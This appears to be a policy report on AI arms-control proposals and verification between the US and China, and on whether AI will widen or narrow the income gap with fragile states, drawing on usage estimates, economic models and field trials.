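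This fits Mueller's view that beliefs about AI matter more than its real capabilities. But the exercise cannot show that the beliefs caused the choices, since people who already favoured a hard line on China may have been more likely to believe in a first-mover advantage. RAND could test this by telling a random half of the groups that the advantage would last and the other half that it would not.

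The exercises are also small and short. According to Girven, RAND had run 52 two-hour sessions, with more than 1,400 player hours. That is about 13 players a session, or roughly 80 for six average-sized runs. The exercises are meant to prepare officials, not to predict what they will do. The players had no career or country at stake, and the way Americans respond to an imaginary Chinese programme reveals very little about how Chinese leaders would respond to a real American one.

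### Attempts at an agreement

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement was useful, but neither side gave up much to make it, and neither can check whether the other is following it. Chinese officials made no concrete commitments in the two governments' private talks about distillation in July 2026. The two governments can evidently discuss AI while competing over it, but they have not shown that they would accept limits on their best models.

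Britain hopes to start with principles. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants to pursue it through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes all the leading competitors, among them the United States, China, Russia, France and Germany. But G20 declarations are not binding, and the group usually works by consensus, which encourages vague wording. Disclosure of incidents may be the most valuable part of the plan, because a government that hears promptly about a rival's accident is less likely to mistake it for an attack.

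OpenAI's proposal is more specific. On the same day as Burnham's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity as the measure, which is lower the better a model predicts text. For example, a model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

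Perplexity is easy to calculate, but Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected within days that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Companies could keep perplexity above the limit while improving their models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Kaplan still published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. Agreement between two American companies would be a start, but it would do little to reassure the US government unless Chinese developers joined.

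### Could anyone check compliance?

Because ordinary inspections would expose too many secrets, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Members could put cryptographic watermarks in military systems, run them on separate hardware and let auditors examine how those systems reach decisions. Other countries would have to follow the same rules to buy military AI from members.

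Rockets are the most helpful precedent that Vaynman and Volpe offer. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos, while space rockets stayed above ground, so outsiders could tell the two apart. Vaynman and Volpe also argue that companies will accept rules to avoid losing customers. American chemical firms joined the Chemical Weapons Convention's system partly because exclusion could have cost them $600 million a year.

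AI is moving in the other direction, since American officers in the Iran war used Claude, a commercial model. A government that wanted to cheat could also leave out the watermark. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that a cartel is feasible only if cheating brings a small, brief advantage and the first state to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its adversaries. A cartel would therefore be least likely to work in the situation Hendrycks and colleagues fear most.

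Checking the chips may be more promising than checking the models. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a small, tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip. The processor could prove what the chip had done and restrict what it could do. A government could then show, without handing over its models, that it had respected a limit on training. If the United States and China could not agree on a design, each could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock whenever the two processors' outputs differed.

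Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in every 1,000, their chance of finding at least one of *n* compromised devices would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The chance would be 63% for 1,000 compromised devices and over 99% for 5,000, but only 1% for ten. Sampling would therefore be likely to expose preparations for a large secret training run, but it would do little to prevent the theft of a finished model, which might require only one compromised device.

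A fixed limit on computing power would also become less effective over time. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability to a sixth each year, developers could reach that capability with a thirty-sixth of the compute after two years. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would give some party a reason to leave the agreement.

Existing chips are another problem because they were built without these devices. Suppose every new chip had one from a certain date and world capacity kept doubling every nine months. Chips without the device would still make up half of that capacity after nine months and an eighth after 27 months. Until then, each government would need a reliable count of the other's older chips. Washington has no such count for China now because of smuggling.

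## Why AI might widen or narrow the gap with fragile states

Most fragile states neither build frontier models nor help negotiate limits on them. AI will still affect what they can export, which of their skilled people stay, and what information their nurses and farmers can get. Some economists expect it to leave these countries further behind. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, however, argues that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century.

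### What a wider gap would mean

Suppose people in a rich country earn $60,000 a year and people in a fragile state earn $600. Without AI, incomes grow by 1.5% a year in the rich country and 1% in the fragile state. The table shows what happens after 25 years if AI changes one or both of these rates.

| Annual growth (rich, fragile) | Rich country | Fragile state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $60,000 | $600 | 100 |
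| 1.5%, 1% | $87,100 | $770 | 113 |
| 3%, 1% | $125,600 | $770 | 163 |
| 3%, 2.5% | $125,600 | $1,110 | 113 |
| 3%, 5% | $125,600 | $2,030 | 62 |

If AI doubles growth in the rich country and does nothing for the fragile state, the ratio rises to 163 instead of 113. People in the fragile state are still 28% richer than they were, so the gap can widen even while the fragile state gains. In the last row, the ratio falls to 62, but the difference in dollars doubles.

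Growth of 1% is a realistic assumption for a struggling country. It is about the median rate since 2021 among fragile economies that have not recovered from the pandemic, according to the World Bank's *One shock after another*. A wider gap can also do harm by itself, because it helps rich countries outbid poor ones for doctors and engineers.

### The case for a wider gap

Many poor countries have grown by selling their plentiful cheap labour and natural resources. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) argues that AI could make both less valuable.

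In the model, the world produces its output *Y* from capital *K* and labour *L*, with *Y* = *K*ᵅ*L*¹⁻ᵅ. Workers receive a share 1 − α of this output, and the poor country has only labour to sell. Automation raises α, so the world produces more but workers get a smaller share. If their share falls from 60% to 50%, they earn less in total unless output rises by at least 20%.

The effect of this change on wages depends on how much capital there is per worker. With three units per worker, output rises by 12% but wages fall by 7%. With 20 units, output rises by 35% and wages by 12%. Wages break even at about six units. Nobody can look up the real figure, because it depends on the units used to measure capital and labour. The model therefore shows that poor countries could lose, but not how likely this is.

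A government could tax the people in its own country who gain from AI and compensate the workers who lose, but no government can do this when the people who gain live in California and the workers who lose live in Dhaka.

Wages might recover later, because investors build more machines when machines become more productive, and more capital per worker raises wages. Korinek and Stiglitz find that workers gain in the long run if capital and labour are the only inputs to production and the return on capital stays the same. Workers may still lose if land or minerals are scarce, and unskilled workers may lose if skilled workers take the gains.

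Poor countries could also lose their best-tested route out of poverty, which is exporting manufactured goods. South Korea took this route, starting with cheap goods and gradually moving on to more complex ones. Korinek and Stiglitz think labour-intensive manufacturing exports will no longer be enough to make a country rich. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that firms may also automate services at home instead of moving them abroad, as they did with call centres. This would come at a bad time for fragile states. The World Bank's *A WBG Strategy for Engaging in FCV Settings (2026-2030)* (2026) projects that over 257 million young people will enter the workforce in countries affected by fragility, conflict and violence by 2035.

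Korinek and Stiglitz wrote before ChatGPT, when automation mostly affected routine work. Generative AI has since proved better at office work than at sewing, so call-centre workers are at risk, while garment workers may be safe until robots improve. Premier Media's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) reports a World Bank finding that generative AI puts jobs in rich countries at risk over three times as often as jobs in low- and middle-income countries.

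**Profits and computing power.** AI is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, so a few companies can serve the whole world. Korinek and Stiglitz fear that the countries where these companies are based will become "superstar countries" and take most of the profits. Governments paid for much of the research behind earlier technologies, and anyone could read it, but AI companies keep much of their research secret. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxes on AI use, notes that countries with the chips can also tax them, while other countries have to rent computing power. Poor countries could sell data, but Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that this would make up for the lost income.

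A country can gain from buying AI from abroad, even if all the profit goes to the foreign seller. A clinic that pays $1,000 for a service worth $5,000 to it gains $4,000. The country loses only if the service replaces local firms that would have paid more in wages and taxes than the service's users gain.

**Emigration.** A programmer needs reliable electricity and paying customers to benefit from AI, so it may raise her pay more abroad than at home and give her more reason to leave. *Fragile and Conflict-Affected Situations*, a World Bank study (Hill, Khadan and Selcuk, 2025), notes that conflict already deprives countries of skilled workers through emigration, displacement, injury and death. Even a few departures can hurt, since a ministry might train three people to run an AI system for customs and lose all of them to employers in Nairobi or Dubai. Many families depend on money that emigrants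 send home, but AI could reduce that too if it took over the emigrants' jobs.

Fragile states have weak defences against harm from AI and would have few ways to retaliate against AI companies. Korinek and Stiglitz expect rich countries and China to write most of the rules for AI, although the harm may be greater elsewhere. Segal warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or content.

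Armed groups may benefit from AI more than governments do. Sudan's army blamed the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group it is fighting, for drone attacks on Port Sudan in May 2025. Cheap AI guidance modules like those used in Ukraine would make such drones harder to jam, and few fragile states can afford good air defences. AI could also help a dictator watch his opponents, which would strengthen his government without making his people better off.

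Great powers may want fragile states for their minerals, data or military bases. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt and signed a minerals partnership with the United States in December 2025. Zimbabwe agreed in 2018 to use facial recognition from the Chinese company CloudWalk, which hoped to improve its software with pictures of African faces. According to Dhanani's *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (2026), India and the Gulf states are also offering AI to poorer countries. Having more potential partners should get fragile states better terms, but Hill and colleagues warn that badly managed mineral wealth can fuel conflict.

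A state that relies on great-power rivalry over AI could lose its patron as suddenly as Somalia did, for example if the patron found another source of minerals. The Soviet Union armed Somalia's dictator, Siad Barre, and used the port of Berbera until Moscow sided with Ethiopia in 1977. The United States then became his patron and gained access to the port. American aid dried up as the Cold War ended, and in January 1991 his government, already losing a civil war, collapsed.

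### The case for a narrower gap

Fragile states are very short of expert knowledge, which AI can supply cheaply. The World Bank recommends "small AI", meaning low-cost tools that work by text message or voice call, even on basic phones and where electricity and internet access are poor. These tools can help health workers screen patients, give farmers better weather forecasts and help teachers plan lessons.

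Many villages have no doctor, so medical advice from AI could improve care there even if it is worse than a doctor's. Suppose that a doctor treats 85 patients in 100 correctly, a nurse alone 60, and a nurse with AI 75. A German hospital that replaced its doctors with nurses using AI would treat 10 fewer patients in every 100 correctly, but a village clinic with only a nurse would treat 15 more if it adopted AI. The clinic's gain would be about half as large if it had the right drugs only half the time.

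Open-weight models make such tools cheap because somebody else has already paid for the training. Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026) quotes Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, as saying that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit. A model with four billion parameters takes up two gigabytes if each parameter is compressed to half a byte. It can run on a fairly cheap smartphone without an internet connection, but is much less capable than a frontier model and may be poor at local languages. An aid agency could run a larger open model on a server and let people reach it by phone. Since the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones, the gap between a village clinic and a Boston hospital might be smaller in software than in any other resource.

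AI is also reaching poorer countries faster than earlier technologies did. By the World Bank's count, the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But these countries, which include Brazil and India, have about three-quarters of the world's people. Less than 1% of ChatGPT use comes from low-income countries, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026).

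Aid agencies could use AI to find the people who most need help. Congo last held a census in 1984, so its official records contain little information about who is poor. Satellite images and phone records can fill some of the gaps, and Togo used both to choose recipients of cash payments during the pandemic. Suppose an agency gives $100 each to 100,000 households, and half of them are among the poorest. If better data raised that share to 70%, the same $10 million would reach 20,000 more of the poorest households. But the method can miss people without phones, and in a war, a list of recipients and where they live could put them in danger.

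Mobile phones are the most encouraging precedent, though they did not close the income gap. After Somalia's government collapsed, private companies built phone networks there without waiting for a state to lay cables to every house, and later built a mobile payment system that most adults use. But Hill and colleagues find that average income in fragile economies fell from a little under half of the level in other developing countries in 2000 to less than a quarter in 2024. Phones spread through most of the fragile economies in those years and probably made people better off, but war, debt and bad government did more to determine how fast these economies grew.

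### Which effects need a working government

| Effect | Likely direction | Does it need a working government? |
|---|---|---|
| Automation abroad reduces demand for cheap labour | Wider | No |
| AI profits go to foreign companies | Wider | No, though a capable government could tax some of them |
| Skilled people leave | Wider | No, and bad government speeds it up |
| Armed groups use AI | Wider | No |
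| Great powers pay for minerals or bases | Either | Yes, to spend the money well |
| People get expert advice by phone | Narrower | Partly, because advice often requires drugs, roads or schools to be useful |
| Aid agencies find the poorest | Narrower | Partly, because agencies need safe access |
| Private firms offer AI services | Narrower | Less than most, if they can get power and a phone signal |
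| AI improves tax collection, courts and schools | Narrower | Yes |

Most of the effects that widen the gap can occur without any action by the fragile state's government, but several of those that could narrow it require that government to act. This is a good reason to expect AI to widen the gap at first, even if the tools are excellent.

AI might help fragile states build the government capacity they lack. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of taxi drivers, whose earnings become easier to tax when they find passengers through an app that records every fare. But a tax office benefits only if its staff collect the money and do not keep it. Officials may also adopt AI before anyone supervises its use. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, which draws on a survey of 60 economies, finds that governments often use AI informally and that their use has outpaced official guidance.

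### Poor countries and fragile ones

Much of this debate is about "developing countries", which include both Bangladesh and South Sudan. Bangladesh earns over 80% of its export income from clothing, so robots that could sew would badly damage its economy. South Sudan exports almost nothing except oil, and would suffer more if AI helped other countries use less oil.

Fragile economies are generally more like South Sudan. Hill and colleagues report that about three-quarters of them are commodity exporters. Manufacturing's share of their exports is about half that in other developing countries, and their services exports are worth about 5% of GDP, compared with 12%. The argument about cheap labour is therefore strongest for poor but stable countries, while the argument about natural resources matters more for fragile ones. One exception is Haiti, which is on the World Bank's conflict list for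 fiscal 2026 but mainly exports clothing. AI might also raise demand for some resources, including copper for data centres and power lines.

Some fragile countries are not especially poor. Iraq, Libya and Ukraine have middle incomes, while Malawi and Rwanda are much poorer but were not on the World Bank's last combined list of fragile and conflict-affected states. Korinek and Stiglitz advise governments to tax the winners and invest in education and digital infrastructure. Malawi or Rwanda could realistically do much of this, but a government that does not control its territory could do very little. Fragile states are also short of money. Hill and colleagues report that about 70% of fragile economies are in debt distress or at high risk of it.

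The World Bank's optimism about AI in developing countries also applies poorly to fragile states. The Bank reports that AI works best with reliable infrastructure, good education, strong institutions and data in local languages. Many developing countries lack some of these, and a country at war may also be losing those it had.

War can also wipe out gains that took decades to build. Hill and colleagues find that a severe conflict, one that kills more than 150 people per million at its start, typically leaves income per person about 20% below earlier forecasts after five years. If AI raised a fragile state's growth from 1% to 2% a year, the extra growth would take about 23 years to make up for that loss. In a country close to war, AI's effect on the chance of fighting could therefore matter more than its effect on clinics or exports.

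## What the evidence shows about AI in fragile states

People in fragile states use AI far less than people in rich countries, though most of these states have no reliable figures. Several AI tools have worked well in trials in poor countries, but few of those trials took place near a war. Armed groups in Sudan, the Sahel and Myanmar depend heavily on drones, most of which don't seem to need AI.

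### How many people use AI

Microsoft estimates AI use in 147 countries and territories. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used generative AI that quarter. The table compares its figures for some fragile states with approximate figures, mostly from 2023, for electricity and internet access from the World Bank and the International Telecommunication Union.

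| Country | Use AI | Have electricity | Use the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, for comparison | 31.3% | 100% | 95% |
| Nigeria | 10.1%* | 60% | 40% |
| Myanmar | 10.0% | 75% | 60% |
| Ukraine | 9.4% | 100% | 80% |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 8.7%* | 20% | 30% |
| Chad | 8.7%* | 10% | 15% |
| Haiti | 8.5% | 50% | 40% |
| Sudan | 7.6%* | 65% | 30% |
| Somalia | 7.6%* | 50% | 30% |
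| South Sudan | 7.6%* | 5% | 10% |
| Syria | 7.5% | 90% | 35% |
| Afghanistan | 6.1%* | 85% | 20% |
| Yemen | no figure | 75% | 20% |

The asterisks mark regional averages. Microsoft had too little data for many countries, so it grouped them with their neighbours (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Diffusion*). Sudan, Somalia, Uganda and five other East African countries therefore all get 7.6%. Of the 21 countries and territories on the World Bank's conflict list for fiscal 2026, 13 have only a regional average. Yemen and the Palestinian territories have no figure, so only Haiti, Iraq, Lebanon, Myanmar, Syria and Ukraine have estimates of their own.

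The average is almost certainly too high for South Sudan, where it would mean that about three-quarters of internet users use AI. In 15 poorly connected countries with better data, Misra and colleagues estimate that 23% of people online use AI. At that rate, the figure for South Sudan would be about 2%.

Microsoft's method also suits rich countries better. It multiplies the share of Windows users who visit AI sites by a score for how many people have a computer or tablet, then adjusts for phones. Most internet users in fragile states have only a phone, so the estimates there depend largely on that adjustment. The device score cannot fall below 0.1, which stops the estimates for the poorest countries from getting close to zero.

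Estimates of AI use can vary widely with the method. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) compares a survey in which 97.5% of Kenyan adults online said they had used AI in the past month with Microsoft's figure of 8.7%. The figures differ partly because Microsoft counts everyone of working age, including people who are offline. But if about a third of Kenyans are online, the survey would still imply that about a third of the population uses AI. People who answer online surveys are probably keener on technology than most, and Microsoft may be missing many people who use AI on their phones.

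AI use is growing at about the same rate in rich and poor countries, so the gap in percentage points is widening. By the second quarter of 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South were using AI, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese report on Microsoft's data. A year earlier, the figures were 22.9% and 13.1%. The gap grew from 9.8 to 12.6 points, but use in the North stayed at about 1.8 times use in the South. Average use in East Africa rose by 19% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, about as fast as the world average, while estimated use in Ukraine rose by only 3%.

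Basic access explains much of the gap. About 70% of people in the North have basic digital skills, compared with 48% in the South. Assuming that only people with those skills use AI, 39% of them use it in the North and 32% in the South, a much smaller difference than in the whole population. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* identifies poor management and weak institutions as further obstacles.

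Language may also limit AI use. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds that people use AI less in countries where most speak languages with little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. It gives Malawi and Laos as examples. Laos is the better example because Malawi's figure is an average across Malawi, Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique.

Usage records for Anthropic's Claude suggest a wider gap. Anthropic's *Economic Index* found that Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its share of the world's working-age population would predict, and Nigeria 0.2 times as much. Across countries, 1% higher income per person went with 0.7% higher use. If that pattern held at the extremes, a country with a hundredth of another's income per person would use Claude about 4% as much per person. However, these figures cover only one company's product, and when Anthropic published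 them in 2025, it did not offer Claude in Afghanistan, Sudan or Syria.

Anthropic (2026) says that income still explains most of the differences in AI use between countries. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, uses the same data to show that this does not hold among middle-income countries. Strauss also argues that the data provide little evidence on whether incomes will converge. Use is a poor guide to economic benefit, since a student who asks a chatbot for help with homework and a company that automates its accounts both count as users.

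### What the forecasts assume

*The Global Impact of AI*, a 2025 working paper by International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists, gives the most detailed forecast of how AI could affect rich and poor countries differently. It models a world economy in which countries differ in how much of their work AI could affect, how ready they are to adopt it, and how easily they can get the necessary technology and data. In the model, AI raises growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access narrow the difference but probably do not remove it.

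The IMF scores 174 countries' readiness for AI from 0 to 1, based on digital infrastructure, skills and labour policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation. The average is 0.68 for advanced economies and 0.32 for low-income countries. The scores can show where a government is weak, but they do not predict how much a better score would add to growth.

The divergence comes largely from the IMF's inputs to the model. It estimated in 2024 that AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies but only 26% in low-income countries, where more people farm or trade in markets. Even if South Sudan's government were perfectly prepared, the country would have fewer office jobs for AI to improve or eliminate than an advanced economy. The forecast would be too pessimistic if AI advice by phone made farmers much more productive, and too optimistic if automation abroad reduced demand for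 a poor country's exports more than the model assumes.

The effects are also fairly small. In the IMF's more optimistic scenario, AI makes world output roughly 4% higher after ten years. If a rich country gained 5% and a poor one 2%, the ratio of their incomes would rise by about 3%. A severe conflict would do a fragile state far more damage.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) expects much larger effects. Its December 2025 report on Asia and the Pacific, *The Next Great Divergence*, says that AI could add around two percentage points to the region's annual growth, which would make output 22% higher after a decade. The report warns that AI could reverse poorer countries' long progress in catching up with richer ones, because countries with electricity, skills and capable governments will gain first. It lists Afghanistan and Myanmar among the countries held back by poor infrastructure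 and skills.

This is more an argument about risks than a forecast from a single model. It depends on early advantages lasting, as they did for countries that industrialised first. If cheap open-weight models let latecomers catch up quickly, the divergence could be brief. The IMF and the UNDP do not model how AI might change the chance of civil war.

### Could poor countries sell computing power?

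Some poor countries have cheap electricity and might hope to earn money by running data centres for foreign customers. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper, builds a trade model of 85 countries to see whether this could work. Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of computing, and its price is roughly the same everywhere. The cost of producing computing power therefore differs by only 12–20% between countries, so other disadvantages can easily outweigh cheap electricity.

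The model adds two costs of selling abroad, one for the delay when data travel a long way and one for distrust, which depends on both the buyer and the seller. Suppose an hour on a chip costs $2.00 in a rich country and $1.80 in a poor one with cheap power. A bank in the rich country that would pay 15% more to keep its data out of the poor one will treat the cheaper offer as if it cost $2.07, and buy at home. When Lokshin includes distrust by buyers in OECD countries, nearly all of the developing countries' export potential disappears.

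Borrowing costs put local companies at a similar disadvantage. If a local company pays ten percentage points more for its capital than a large American one, each chip costs it an extra $0.29 an hour, about four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers. The figure is plausible, because an extra 10% a year on a $30,000 chip comes to $0.34 an hour before the company has repaid any of the loan.

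Actual investment fits the argument. Kyrgyzstan is potentially the cheapest producer in the model, but it has five megawatts of data centres and virtually no foreign investment in them. Malaysia, India and Brazil have average costs but attract far more money. A small country can still attract a large project. In Armenia, a company is installing 50,000 AI chips as part of a $4 billion investment.

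Lokshin's result depends on how large a premium buyers demand, which is hard to observe. Ethiopia, which was on the World Bank's conflict list for fiscal 2026, offers an informal check. Its cheap hydroelectricity has attracted about two dozen bitcoin-mining companies, which have no customers' data to protect, but it has not attracted AI companies on a similar scale. Chinese companies might be less wary than American ones of using data centres in such countries, but the American licensing rule of November 2026 would make it harder for those data centres to get good chips.

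### Which tools have worked in trials?

Togo's use of phone records during the pandemic is the best-documented case of using AI to find the poorest people. Emily Aiken, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues surveyed about 9,000 phone users, then trained a model to predict people's consumption from their patterns of calls, texts and mobile payments. The government and the charity GiveDirectly used the predictions to choose recipients in the 100 poorest districts, and eventually sent nearly 140,000 people about $14 a month for five months. In a 2022 paper in *Nature*, the researchers estimated that this method wrongly excluded 4–21% fewer poor people than choosing by location. A complete register of households would have been more accurate, but Togo did not have one.

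A later randomised trial found that the payments improved food security and mental health. Phone data had been good enough to rank people by poverty, but the researchers could not tell from phone data alone that these small payments had helped. A study in Bangladesh then found that questionnaires about people's homes and belongings identified the poorest households more accurately than phone data did. Phone data could still be better value in very large programmes because they cost little to use.

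In Afghanistan, many of the same researchers compared phone records with a World Bank programme's list of extremely poor households in Balkh province. Phone data identified these households nearly as accurately as surveys of income and possessions did, and combining the two was more accurate than using either alone. However, the study was retrospective, covered just over 500 households that had phones, and did not lead to anyone receiving aid. The data also predate the Taliban's takeover in 2021. Human Rights Watch later warned that the Taliban controlled biometric systems that foreign donors had helped to build. This is a strong argument against leaving a detailed register of the population in a country where the government might fall.

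In 2024 the World Bank tested an after-school English programme in a study of about 800 secondary-school students in Benin City, Nigeria. Students in the programme used Microsoft's Copilot with a teacher's guidance for six weeks. Their English improved by 0.23 standard deviations more than that of students outside it, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so the study cannot separate the effect of AI from that of more time with a teacher. Nigeria was on the World Bank's conflict list for fiscal 2026, but Benin City is hundreds of kilometres from the insurgency in the north-east.

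A chatbot can help teachers even when their internet connection is very poor. In Sierra Leone, which had a civil war until 2002, Daniel Björkegren and colleagues studied 469 teachers who sent a chatbot about 40,000 questions over 17 months. Loading an average web page used about 3,000 times as much data as a chatbot answer. In a blind comparison, other teachers rated the chatbot's answers as more helpful and more often correct than search results. The study did not measure whether pupils learned more.

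**Medical advice.** OpenAI and Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in Nairobi, tested an AI system that checked clinicians' notes and warned them of possible mistakes. The 2025 study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed a sample and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the system. Patients' reports of whether they felt better showed no clear difference. Managers had to coach staff to act on the warnings. PATH, a health charity, has since started a randomised trial that measures how patients fare.

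**Business advice.** Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 Kenyan small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp. It had no effect on average revenue and profits. Owners who were doing well beforehand did about 15% better with the adviser, while those who were doing badly did about 8% worse. The weaker owners asked about harder problems, and advice that sounds sensible can be wrong for a struggling shop. A government that gave everyone an AI adviser might therefore widen the gap between the country's stronger and weaker businesses.

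Kenya, Togo and Sierra Leone were not on the World Bank's last combined list of fragile and conflict-affected states. These trials show much about what AI can do in a poor country at peace, where clinics have drugs and teachers come to work, but much less about what it can do in Sudan or South Sudan. The teaching and medical trials used models from around 2024, so newer ones might do better.

### AI in civil wars

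Most of the drones used in the wars in Sudan and the Sahel fly by remote control or to programmed coordinates, neither of which requires AI. In Sudan, the army uses Turkish and Iranian drones, and the Rapid Support Forces use Chinese-made ones. Investigators can usually identify the model from wreckage or satellite images, but they seldom learn what software was on board. In the Sahel, JNIM, al-Qaeda's local affiliate, drops explosives from commercial quadcopters while a pilot watches through a camera.

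Myanmar shows how much ordinary drones can do. In October 2023, an alliance of rebel armies used large numbers of them to bomb military outposts as part of an offensive that captured many towns. The army responded with jammers and its own Chinese-made drones. Jamming made AI guidance useful in Ukraine, so jamming in a civil war is a better sign than the number of drones that AI weapons will appear there.

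The closest thing to an early case in a fragile state comes from Libya. UN experts reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating fighters there in 2020. They wrote that the drones were programmed to attack without needing a link to an operator, and many newspapers called this the first attack by an autonomous weapon. But the experts did not show that the drones had selected targets by themselves or killed anyone.

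The evidence of AI propaganda is much stronger. In 2023 the BBC exposed a TikTok campaign that used a cloned voice to impersonate Omar al-Bashir, Sudan's former dictator, in recordings that received hundreds of thousands of views. In Burkina Faso, supporters of the military government have spread AI-generated videos of foreigners and celebrities praising its leader, Ibrahim Traoré. Nobody has measured how many viewers believed this material, or whether any took up arms because of it.

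AI can also make true information easier to dismiss. When rumours spread in 2023 that the leader of the Rapid Support Forces was dead, some Sudanese dismissed recordings of him as AI fakes. He then toured several African capitals and met leaders there in person. A commander whose soldiers have filmed a massacre could likewise claim that the footage is fake.

### What is being done about access?

The largest plans are mostly still targets. In February 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with AI skills, data and computing power. Four American technology companies are investing more than that every two days. African governments and their partners announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund in Kigali in April 2025, but they were aiming to raise that sum from public, private and charitable sources over several years. Microsoft said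 in 2026 that it was on course to invest $50 billion in the Global South by the end of the decade. It had already promised $17.5 billion to India, so fragile states will probably get little.

Cassava Technologies, an African company, plans to install about 12,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Qatar may receive 25 times as many. A local shortage of chips matters more for universities and companies that want to train their own models than for people using simple tools, which can run on a phone or a foreign server.

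Smaller projects are closer to what fragile states need. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI have promised $50 million in money, technology and support to bring AI to 1,000 clinics in Africa by 2028, starting in Rwanda. That is about $50,000 per clinic. African researchers funded by the Gates Foundation have recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 African languages so that developers can build tools people can talk to. Nigeria's government aims to train three million people in technical skills by 2027, though the training covers much more than AI.

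Governments and donors can also take away access to AI. Access Now, a group that campaigns for digital rights, counted 85 internet shutdowns in Myanmar in 2024, more than in any other country, and the army ordered most of them. A model stored on a phone would still work during a shutdown, but most people use AI through the internet. In July 2025 the United States closed USAID, its main aid agency, which had paid for many of the health workers and data systems that AI tools would support.

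Expanding access to electricity may increase AI use more than any of the AI programmes. Nearly 600 million Africans have no electricity, and the World Bank and the African Development Bank aim to connect 300 million people by 2030. Chad, Congo, Niger and Nigeria were among the first 12 countries to agree national plans under this electricity programme. In Chad, where about one person in ten has electricity, families who get it will probably use it for light and charging phones long before they use AI.
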